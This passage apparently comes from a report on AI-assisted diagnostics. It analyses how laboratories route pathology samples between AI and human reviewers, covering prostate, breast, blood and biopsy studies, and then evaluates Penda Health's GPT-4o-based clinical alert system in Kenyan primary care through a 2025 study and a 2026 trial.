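How many checks a hospital needs depends on the standard it sets for the AI. In the biopsy example, the first reader missed 24 cases among 9,224 normal results, or 2.6 per 1,000. The hospital would need about 1,150 checks without a miss to show that the AI's miss rate was no higher. But the AI closes only the cases it is most confident about, and a person might miss far fewer than 2.6 per 1,000 of those. For a fair comparison, the hospital would have to measure how often people miss disease in the same cases. It would also need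 a new audit if it changed the threshold, because the AI would then close a different set of cases.

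## Routing samples for closer review in a laboratory

Laboratories were selecting samples for a second look long before modern AI. In the United States, rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears (samples of cells from the cervix) that staff read as normal. These must include some smears from women at high risk of cervical cancer and some chosen at random, and the laboratory can't report their results until the second reading is done. But a random 10% sample catches few errors, because if 10,000 smears read as normal include 25 misses, the sample will contain only about two or three of them.

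AutoPap, a computerised microscope from the American company NeoPath, offered a better way to choose which smears to rescreen. It scored each smear by how likely it was to be abnormal, and people checked the highest-scoring ones again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use in 1995. In 1998 it also approved AutoPap for sorting smears before anyone had read them. A laboratory could then file up to 25% of its smears as normal without a person looking at them, while AutoPap chose at least another 15% for a second reading.

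Later results were mixed. In MAVARIC, a British trial published in 2011, reading assisted by AutoPap's successor or a rival machine was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or severe precancerous changes. Many screening programmes have since switched to testing for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancers, and examine cells only if that test is positive.

### From arrival to report

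A laboratory that uses AI can send a sample along five routes. Routine samples go to one reader in the normal order, and urgent ones go to the top of the queue. A second reader examines a sample if the AI's confidence is low or its answer contradicts the first reader's. A specialist reviews samples unlike anything in the model's training data and samples of diseases that local pathologists rarely see. If the material is too poor to interpret, the laboratory repeats the test with a new scan, stain or sample. Some samples need two routes at once, such as an urgent sample that also needs a specialist.

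The procedure below combines practices from the laboratories described in this section. Under the rule that covers most overrides, anyone who handles a sample can send it for closer review, but only a pathologist can reduce the level of review.

| Step | What happens | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the sample | Staff match the label to the request and check that there is enough material | A technologist can reject the sample or ask for another |
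| Check the image | Software or a technologist looks for blur, missing tissue and poor staining | A technologist can order a new scan, and a pathologist can use a microscope instead |
| Reject out-of-scope material | Samples of the wrong organ or type go to a person without an AI result | A pathologist can exclude any case, but only the laboratory director can add a new type of sample, after testing the model on it |
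| Run the model | The system stores the answer, the confidence estimate and the software version | If the model fails or is late, staff use the ordinary process |
| Assign a route | Software proposes a route | Any member of staff can choose closer review, but only a pathologist can choose less |
| Record the first opinion | The pathologist saves a diagnosis before seeing the AI's | The pathologist can change it later, but the system keeps both versions |
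| Resolve disagreement | The pathologist orders another stain or asks a colleague, then an outside specialist if needed | The pathologist can add a review but can't skip a required one |
| Release the report | A pathologist signs it | The pathologist can reject the AI's answer or hold the report |

Gilligan's *From Intake to Interpretation* describes pilots at Mayo Clinic Laboratories in the United States in which software reads the details on labels and paperwork and suggests where a sample should go. A technologist checks the suggestion before the sample moves on. For complex tests, confidence thresholds determine which cases proceed to an expert and which stop for manual triage. The article comes from the laboratory itself and gives no error rates.

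The quality and scope checks come before the model, as in TRUECAM, because a confidence estimate means little for a blurred slide or the wrong organ. A patient whose sample fails a check should keep their place in the queue. If the doctor marked the sample as urgent, the new scan is urgent too.

On the urgent route, the first opinion is hard to keep independent of the AI, because a pathologist who finds a sample at the top of the queue with a leukaemia flag already knows the AI's answer. The same AI can't then independently check that pathologist's opinion, so a difficult case needs a second opinion from another person.

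### Prostate biopsies at three English hospitals

The ARTICULATE PRO study tested much of this procedure on live cases. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes how pathologists in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol used Paige Prostate, commercial software that marks suspicious areas on biopsy slides and grades cancers. They read 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases with AI. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from Grade Group 1, the least aggressive, to Grade Group 5. The grade helps doctors decide whether to offer treatment or active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses.

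In one phase of the study, the AI acted as a second reader. The pathologist finished the case, including any extra stains, and locked a report before opening the AI's results. The study required adjudication if the AI's answer would change the case from benign to suspicious or cancerous, or the reverse. It also did so if the highest grades differed, except between grades 4 and 5, because that difference rarely affects immediate treatment. To adjudicate, the pathologist ordered another stain or asked a colleague, who could see both opinions.

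Two hospitals completed this phase, with 386 cases. The second read led to changes in 21 reports (5.4%), and panels of hospital specialists judged that five of these changes (1.3%) could have affected care:

- One man became eligible for active surveillance after his grade fell, but he chose treatment.
- Another was no longer offered surveillance because his grade rose, and he had surgery.
- A third became more likely to be offered treatment instead of watchful waiting.
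- A benign result became a Grade Group 1 cancer, and the patient went on surveillance.
- A benign result became "suspicious but not conclusive", which lowered the threshold for another biopsy if the patient's blood tests worsened.

These changes took a lot of work. The rules sent 142 cases (37%) to adjudication, or about seven for each changed report and 28 for each change that could have affected care. The third hospital stopped this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and adjudication took too long. A laboratory outside a study would have fewer forms to fill in, but it would still have to settle the disagreements.

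The changes don't show that the AI graded cancers better than the pathologists. Nineteen of the 21 changed the grade, and the final grade matched the AI's in only nine. In the other ten, it matched neither the AI's grade nor the pathologist's original one. In two of those ten, the AI had proposed a higher grade than the pathologist and the reviewers settled on a lower one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having someone look again. Pathologists often disagree about grades, so a second look at cases chosen in some other way might also have changed a few. The study did not compare the AI with a routine second reading by another pathologist.

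Pathologists may also work differently when they know that AI will check their cases. Oxford University Hospitals' *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports that the software identified suspicious areas that were difficult to spot. But in the case that changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already seen the area and thought it was probably harmless. Browning and colleagues write that the pathologist would have ordered an extra stain without the AI, but waited to see whether the software marked the area. The study counts this as a diagnosis changed by AI, although the ordinary process would probably have found the cancer too.

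Extra stains became less common, but in a different phase, in which pathologists could see the AI's results from the start. The researchers compared this phase with an earlier one without AI:

| Hospital | Cases with extra stains before AI | Cases with extra stains when the AI's results were visible from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% |

The reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for the mix of diagnoses, though other things may have changed between the two phases. Reports also came out about 30 hours sooner at hospital A, with no clear change at the other two. A laboratory that uses the AI only as a second reader gets an independent check but will probably save fewer stains, because the pathologist has already ordered them by the time the AI's results appear.

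The AI's "nothing suspicious" results were less reliable than the pathologists thought. In the final survey, all eight who replied agreed that the AI did not generally miss suspicious areas, and the group ranked support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function. Yet of the 54 cases that the AI cleared in the second-read phase, 11 were not benign. Two contained cancer, and nine contained small areas that were suspicious but not conclusive, which the software was not trained to identify as a separate category. The software did better when pathologists could see its results from the start, with six such areas and no cancers among 120 cleared cases. But the reference diagnosis was the one the pathologist reached with the AI's help, which may make the AI look more accurate than it was.

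At least two of the three hospitals have adopted AI-assisted reporting for the long term. Paige, which makes the software, helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data. The study did not follow patients long enough to show whether the changed reports improved their health.

### Breast biopsies with one human reader instead of two

In DEBORAH, a trial at five UK centres, the AI replaced one of the readers, whereas in ARTICULATE PRO it was an extra reader. Bailey (2026), a pathologist at Northwest Anglia NHS Foundation Trust, describes the trial in *Trials on the Ibex Galen AI algorithm are reporting encouraging results*. Before DEBORAH, his department double-reported every breast biopsy.

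For the first three months, a pathologist examined each biopsy, wrote a report and compared it with the result from Galen, software made by Ibex. A second pathologist looked at the biopsy only if the two disagreed. If the local pathologists couldn't agree, they asked an outside specialist. Bailey writes that very few cases needed arbitration.

For the next nine months, Galen read each biopsy first and ordered extra stains according to set rules. The pathologist then received the slide and the stains together, which usually made a second session unnecessary. Galen read 9,143 biopsies across the two phases. Its sensitivity for malignancy was 100% and its specificity was 99.6%. Its sensitivity for ductal carcinoma in situ was 96.8%.

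These figures can't show whether it was safe to replace the second pathologist. Bailey does not say how the trial established the correct diagnosis. If it relied on the final report, a cancer that both the pathologist and Galen called benign would count as a correct benign result, because nobody looked again. To find such cases, the trial would need either years of follow-up or a second pathologist to read a sample of the biopsies on which the first pathologist and Galen agreed.

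The savings are easier to measure. At Northwest Anglia, the use of extra stains fell by 79% on benign biopsies and by 11% overall, and costs fell by £9.51 per patient. Reports still took six days, but the workload had grown by 16%. A quarter of biopsies needed more stains than Galen had ordered. After the trial, Bailey therefore worked with Ibex to improve the rules, which cut the share to below 5%. His department still uses Galen, though the trial's full results had not been published when he wrote in April 2026.

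### Sorting blood samples at ARUP

In blood testing, an AI can save time by replacing a technologist's early check while a pathologist still reads every case. ARUP Laboratories, an American reference laboratory, is developing such an AI for flow cytometry, which identifies cells by attaching fluorescent markers to them and measuring the light they give off as they pass through a laser. Normally, a technologist reviews the first results and decides which markers to test next, and a pathologist then reviews the case.

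ARUP Laboratories' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence To Solve Diagnostic Challenges* describes a model already in use that identifies likely cases of acute leukaemia, which needs urgent treatment, and moves them to the top of the pathologists' queue. The model changes when a pathologist reads a case but doesn't remove any review, so if it misses a leukaemia, a pathologist still reads that case in the normal order.

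In the next planned use, cases that the model predicts to be normal would skip part of the technologist's check and go straight to the pathologist. One of the developers estimates that the model could identify at least half of normal cases with a "super low risk of misclassification", but the article gives no figure for that risk. The pathologist's review is only a partial safeguard, because if the model wrongly predicts that a sample is normal, nobody may order the extra markers that would reveal the disease, and the pathologist would have to notice that something was missing. A laboratory could test for this by having technologists keep reviewing every case for a few months and counting how often they ordered useful markers for samples the model predicted to be normal.

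ARUP also freezes each model once it passes its tests, so the software can't change with new data unless staff test it again. No model it has deployed completes a process without a pathologist's review.

### Recognising unfamiliar blood cells

A blood smear, a thin film of blood on a glass slide, contains thousands of cells, far more than a person can examine. A few abnormal ones may be the first sign of leukaemia. According to *Deep Learning in Hematology*, some analysers with FDA clearance already photograph white blood cells and sort them into provisional classes, which a trained technician then verifies. CytoDiffusion, a research system, is meant to identify the cells that most need human review. So far, its developers have tested it only on stored images.

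Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025), in *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, built CytoDiffusion from a diffusion model, the kind of AI that many image generators use. Such a model learns to remove random noise from images. CytoDiffusion uses this skill to classify a cell:

1. The software compresses the image of the cell into a set of numbers and adds random noise to them.
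2. The model tries to predict the noise, once for each possible cell type. It makes one prediction as if the cell were a monocyte, another as if it were a lymphocyte, and so on.
3. The software compares each prediction with the noise it actually added. The error is usually smallest for the type that the cell most resembles.
4. It repeats the test with new noise and drops any type that falls clearly behind, until one is left.

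The model takes an average of 42 rounds and 1.8 seconds per cell, or six minutes for 200 cells examined one at a time. It spends longer on difficult cells because the leading types stay close together for more rounds.

The confidence estimate is the difference between the two smallest of these errors, as Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024) explain in a preprint of the paper. If "monocyte" fits best, for example, confidence is high when no other type comes close and low when another type fits almost as well.

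On 1,000 test images, CytoDiffusion agreed with the experts' labels 89.4% of the time, and its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. Its confidence also predicted whether an individual expert would classify an image correctly, and did so better than the six experts' ratings of their own confidence, so it seems to measure how hard a cell is to identify. Deltadahl and colleagues propose that laboratories process high-confidence cells automatically and send the rest to people.

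The curve that the researchers fitted to the system's results allows for some errors even at the highest confidence, although Deltadahl told the University of Cambridge, "Our model would never say it was certain and then be wrong." Before using the system to skip reviews, a laboratory would have to count such errors on its own slides.

CytoDiffusion also has to detect cell types that were missing from its training data. To test this, the researchers removed all blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, from one training set. The software then gave each test cell a normality score, which should be low for unfamiliar types. It flagged 90.5% of the blasts and correctly left 96.2% of the normal cells unflagged. A standard image classifier flagged only 28.1% of the blasts.

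These results are for single cells, but a laboratory has to make a decision about a whole smear. Suppose it examines 200 white cells from each patient and the errors are independent. The software would wrongly flag about eight cells on a completely normal smear, so a rule that sent every smear with a flagged cell to a person would send almost all of them. The laboratory would instead need to set a minimum number of flagged cells:

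| Blasts among 200 white cells | Blasts flagged | Normal cells flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 (1%) | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 40 (20%) | 36 | 6 | 42 |

The numbers are rounded averages. A smear with 20% blasts would stand out, but one with 1% would look almost the same as a normal smear. To detect a few abnormal cells, the software would need a much lower rate of false flags, or a person would have to look at the flagged cells from every smear. Reviewing only the flagged cells could still save time, since eight or nine cells are much quicker to check than 200.

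### Errors that remain after withholding uncertain results

A laboratory can also use an AI to score samples and withhold the results with the lowest confidence. This can still leave errors, as a test on breast cancer shows. Pathologists score the protein HER2 as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+, based on how strongly a stain colours the cancer cells, and doctors use the score to choose drugs. In *Automated HER2 scoring with uncertainty quantification using lensfree holography and deep learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that scores images of stained tissue from a cheap scanner without lenses.

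The AI analysed each of 412 tissue samples 256 times, with different parts of its networks switched off at random. The researchers combined the strength and consistency of its answers into a confidence score and withheld results below a threshold. They tried two sets of thresholds. These counts follow from their published percentages:

| | Nothing withheld | Looser thresholds | Stricter thresholds |
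|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results withheld | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong results withheld | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Wrong results released | 79 | 63 | 55 |
| Accuracy of released results | 80.8% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Even the stricter thresholds caught only 30.4% of the errors. Of the 364 results the AI would have released, 55 were wrong, or about one in seven, although the AI was fairly confident about them. The stricter thresholds were also less efficient, since they withheld 20 more results than the looser ones but caught only eight more errors.

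The AI withheld some of the worst errors, including every result in which it had scored a 3+ sample as 0, which could deny a patient a drug that targets HER2. When samples are classed only as low (0 or 1+) or high (2+ or 3+), the number of wrong results released fell from about 31 to 19. That is a better result, but a pathologist would still need to check the samples that the AI was confident about. The researchers used existing tissue samples, and no laboratory used the results to treat patients.

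### Diseases the model has not learned

A model trained on common diseases may give a confident wrong answer when given a case of a rare one. This matters in stomach and bowel biopsies, where ten common findings account for about 90% of cases and dozens of rarer diseases, including many cancers, make up the rest. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, tested a way to flag rare diseases without training a model on them.

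For stomach biopsies, the researchers trained a network to distinguish small image patches showing common stomach findings from patches of other organs, such as the kidney and liver. To do this well, the network has to learn in detail what common stomach tissue looks like, so it may also give a high anomaly score to a stomach disease absent from its training data. Each slide's score is the average score of the most anomalous tenth of its patches. The researchers trained a separate network for the colon in the same way.

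The AUROC for telling rare diseases from common findings was 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon on slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, and 94.5% and 85.9% on slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner. The networks gave high scores to many kinds of cancer, including lymphomas and melanomas that had spread from elsewhere. In the colon, they failed to detect a harmless brown discoloration and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line on the tissue surface.

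The researchers also calculated how many biopsies a laboratory could clear as free of rare disease. The answer depends on the share of rare diseases that the system has to flag:

| Share of rare diseases flagged | Stomach biopsies cleared | Colon biopsies cleared | Colon biopsies cleared if the two missed conditions are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
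| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

One of the researchers says in an announcement by LMU Munich's *AI in medicine* that AI could automatically diagnose a quarter to a third of cases. The stomach results support this better than the colon results do. Leaving out the harmless discoloration is reasonable because missing it does no damage. But spirochaetosis is an infection, and a laboratory can't exclude it from the calculation in practice because its staff don't know in advance which patients have it.

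The 100% figure is also uncertain, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same slides on which they measured the result, and only 200 of those slides showed rare diseases. A new patient's disease could easily score lower than any of them. A low anomaly score means only that the tissue resembles a common finding, which may itself be a disease, so a second model or a pathologist would still have to identify the finding. For now, the method is better suited to sending unusual biopsies to a specialist than to deciding that ordinary ones need no further review. Like CytoDiffusion, it has been tested only on stored images.

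### Samples that should always have a human reader

Paige Prostate, Galen and ARUP's leukaemia model are all in use on patients' samples, and a pathologist still reviews every case. A laboratory that wants to let an AI close some cases alone should start by listing the samples for which it will never do so:

- Samples that fail a quality or scope check. The model's confidence has no proven meaning for them.
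- Samples that the AI or any member of staff considers cancerous or suspicious. A false positive could lead to surgery or chemotherapy.
- Samples from patients whose history makes an unusual result more likely, such as an earlier cancer, a transplant or hormone treatment that changes the look of prostate tissue.
- Samples that could belong to a borderline category the model was not trained to identify, like the small suspicious areas that Paige Prostate missed.
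- Samples from patients who may have a disease that the standard stain shows poorly. Some forms of bowel inflammation are an example, so a "normal" AI result can't rule them out.
- Samples whose result conflicts with a scan, an endoscopy or another test.
- A random share of the cases that the AI would otherwise close, as an audit of its errors. The people who read them should not know that the AI has called them normal.

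## Running an AI check during a patient visit

Clinicians often have to make several decisions while the patient is in the room, so an AI check has to arrive within seconds or minutes, whereas a laboratory can hold a sample until someone has checked it. In primary care, the AI check also has to cover almost any illness. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has built a check called AI Consult that uses a large language model to read the clinician's notes during the visit.

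Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a supervised internship. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one of them, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

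### What the model reads and returns

In the system described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the clinical officer fills in the main complaint, notes on the history and examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines during the visit. Each time the officer leaves one of these fields, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The first check covers the patient's age, sex, vital signs and main complaint. Later checks add the notes, test results, diagnosis and finally the treatment.

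Each check has its own prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with the record. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarises relevant guidelines, defines three levels of severity and gives examples of each. The model returns one colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
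- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

When officers get a red alert, they can change the record, which triggers a new check, or leave it as it is. In one case, a two-year-old had been vomiting and a blood test showed anaemia, but the officer diagnosed only tonsillitis. After a red alert, the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

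### What the colours mean

The colours are judgements of severity that depend on the wording of Penda's prompts. For example, the model is instructed to return yellow if a patient looks slightly pale and the officer has not ordered a blood count, and red if a blood count shows anaemia that the officer leaves out of the diagnosis. Neither colour corresponds to a stated probability that the officer is wrong. AI Consult also doesn't ask the model for its confidence, and the confidence that language models state is often badly calibrated.

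Korom and colleagues did test whether the colours were related to errors. Independent physicians read the records of a sample of visits and judged whether each part of the visit contained a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how often they found one, according to the last colour that the model gave for that part:

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
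| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were much more common with red results than with green ones. But physicians still found errors in a third of the treatment plans marked green, so a green result is weak reassurance. For tests, the colours had no clear relationship with errors.

Without a numerical score, the system is also harder to adjust. A laboratory with a risk score can raise the threshold and calculate from past cases how many fewer alerts it will get. Penda has to reword the prompt and run the model again to find out, and the new wording can change results for patients it was not meant to affect. Penda can test new wording safely in what it calls shadow mode, in which the model checks every visit but the officer doesn't see the results.

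### On request or automatic

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when the officer clicked a button and chose what to ask about. According to Korom and colleagues, officers used it in about 60% of visits, and they often ignored advice that was correct and useful. Like second opinions in pathology, a check that runs only on request tends to miss errors that clinicians are confident about.

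Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined this version more closely in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Officers used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024, and use rose over the period. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found that officers had changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of them. The AI reduced a risk in the officer's original plan in 118 cases (8.0%). It gave potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and officers adopted at least part of that advice in 67. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

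Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be well below 1 in 1,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. A clinic that audits its own system should therefore have outside reviewers grade some of the same cases.

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with the automatic checks. This extended the check to visits in which the officer would not have asked for help, but it also let the software interrupt any visit.

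### When to interrupt

Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Running the check as the officer leaves each field gives advice earlier, but in testing it could produce repeated red alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the officer was typing, acknowledging it triggered a check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another. Engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a new check.

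Officers waited after each field in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green check mark to show that the check had finished. Answers slowed down when many officers started using the system at once, until engineers rewrote part of the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. Slower reasoning models might have given better advice, but too late for officers to use it.

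The main risk of frequent interruptions is alert fatigue, in which clinicians ignore warnings after receiving too many unhelpful ones. In early tests, the model raised red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that officers had no time to fill. Penda has since told the model not to use red for gaps such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert when they are needed to choose tests or make a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that Penda also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which its clinics do not routinely take.

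Even so, red alerts remained very common. In shadow mode, the first check gave a red result for at least one part of the visit in 45–50% of visits. In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, the safety net showed an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations. Some of the difference is reasonable, because primary care involves more decisions and physicians found many more errors in it. But officers also complained about alerts that didn't take their notes into account. One officer prescribed injections for patients who were vomiting everything they swallowed, recorded the reason and still got a red alert. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

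Better alerts alone did not persuade officers to act. In the first month of the new version, officers who could see the alerts left at least one part of the record red in 35–40% of visits, about the same as officers who could not see them. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach their colleagues and showed each officer how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell to about 20% among officers with AI and stayed near 40% among the rest. This rate is a useful measure of whether staff respond to alerts, but it can reward officers for clearing a red alert even when the model is wrong.

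### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda introduced the automatic version through a quality improvement study at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI.

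In the main part of the study, which followed the first month, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Going by the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. In the first month, before the coaching began, the reductions were 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance.

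Officers with AI also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits with a red result on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes. Officers may also have learned which details to include in their notes to avoid a red result, and we can't distinguish these two effects using the alert rate.

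Visits with AI had fewer errors but took longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 minutes without it, with most of the difference in visits that triggered many checks. The AI did not clearly improve how patients felt. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

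Korom and colleagues also reviewed two deaths, one in each group, and judged both potentially preventable if officers had seen and followed the alerts. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose officer did not have AI. The model, running in shadow mode, produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer had AI. The model recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

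The model flagged danger in two patients who died, but these cases are weak evidence that it would have saved them. The reviewers knew the outcomes, and the model gave red results in almost half of all visits, so it would often have flagged a patient who later died even if its alerts were unrelated to the risk of death. Its specific advice about oxygen is stronger evidence than the red results.

OpenAI paid for the study, advised Penda on developing the system, selected the physicians who rated the records and took part in the analysis. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the results, but a more independent test was still needed.

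### No clear effect on patients in the 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that test at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but did not help design or analyse the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

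The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures, without knowing which officers had used AI.

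Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, which for an outcome this rare means a risk about 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, or from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failures.

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw officers without AI and only 90 saw officers with it. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group's patients, the raw figures make AI look worse than it is. This invented example with two clinics shows how:

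| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures were common. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by allowing each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. Its result of 0.77 is therefore fairer than the raw comparison, but it is still an estimate. NPR reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures.

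The quality of the notes did improve. When the physicians rated 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with AI were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in several decisions, including whether officers used antibiotics correctly for fever, treated newly diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist.

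### How officers responded to red alerts

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If 35–45% of those visits produced a red alert and the sample was typical, roughly 6,000 to 7,500 visits a year would involve advice that was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

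Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases, so officers seem to have often disregarded sound advice, at least in part. But the physicians could judge only from the records, which may have left out a good reason for the officer's decision, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

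### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

Treatment rarely failed, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about 570 of every 1,000 visits without AI. In the trial, treatment failed for only about 20 of every 1,000 patients. Even if errors had caused every one of those failures, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure. AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits in the 2025 study, so at that rate it might prevent at most two or three failures per 1,000.

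The trial was far too small to detect a fall of 2.5 failures per 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or 10 per 1,000. With the same statistical assumptions, detecting the smaller fall would take about 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000 for a meaningful difference. The benefit could be larger than 2.5 per 1,000 if the errors that AI Consult prevents are more dangerous than average, and its red alerts are meant to catch such errors.

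Many illnesses also get better despite poor treatment, as when a child with a cold is given an unnecessary antibiotic. More than half of treatment plans in the 2025 study contained an error, but about 96% of the patients who answered the follow-up call felt better within eight days. Other errors do harm only later, and a 14-day trial would usually miss the benefit of finding anaemia or a heart defect. Patients' own reports can also mislead. In the same study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they felt that the officer had taken their illness seriously.

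Officers did not follow all of the advice, and the trial gave them no incentive to do so. This must have reduced any benefit, but it can't fully explain the result, because officers followed enough of the advice to improve their ratings. In the 2025 study, coaching halved the share of visits that were still rated red at the end, but patients still did not report clearly better recoveries.

The ratings may also exaggerate how much care improved, because physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the 2025 study the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in the history and examination, where a missing sentence can count as an error even if the officer asked the question. When Korom and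 colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the records, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest the model's figure may be higher because a similar model had helped shape the notes.

Some of the improvement was real, however. In the 2025 study, the share of visits with an inappropriate medicine fell from 59% to 52%, which reflects treatment decisions as well as record-keeping. In the trial, antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI, while running the model cost 4 cents.

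The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, at the same clinics, so some officers assigned to work without AI had probably just spent weeks using it. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, as Korom and colleagues believe, that would have reduced the difference between the groups. Penda already had a strong quality programme, so the same system might help more in clinics without one.

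### Newer models and other trials

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. A newer model might raise fewer needless alerts and give unsafe advice less often. But the physicians already considered more than 90% of the red-alert advice safe and appropriate, so better advice may not change patients' outcomes much unless officers act on more of it.

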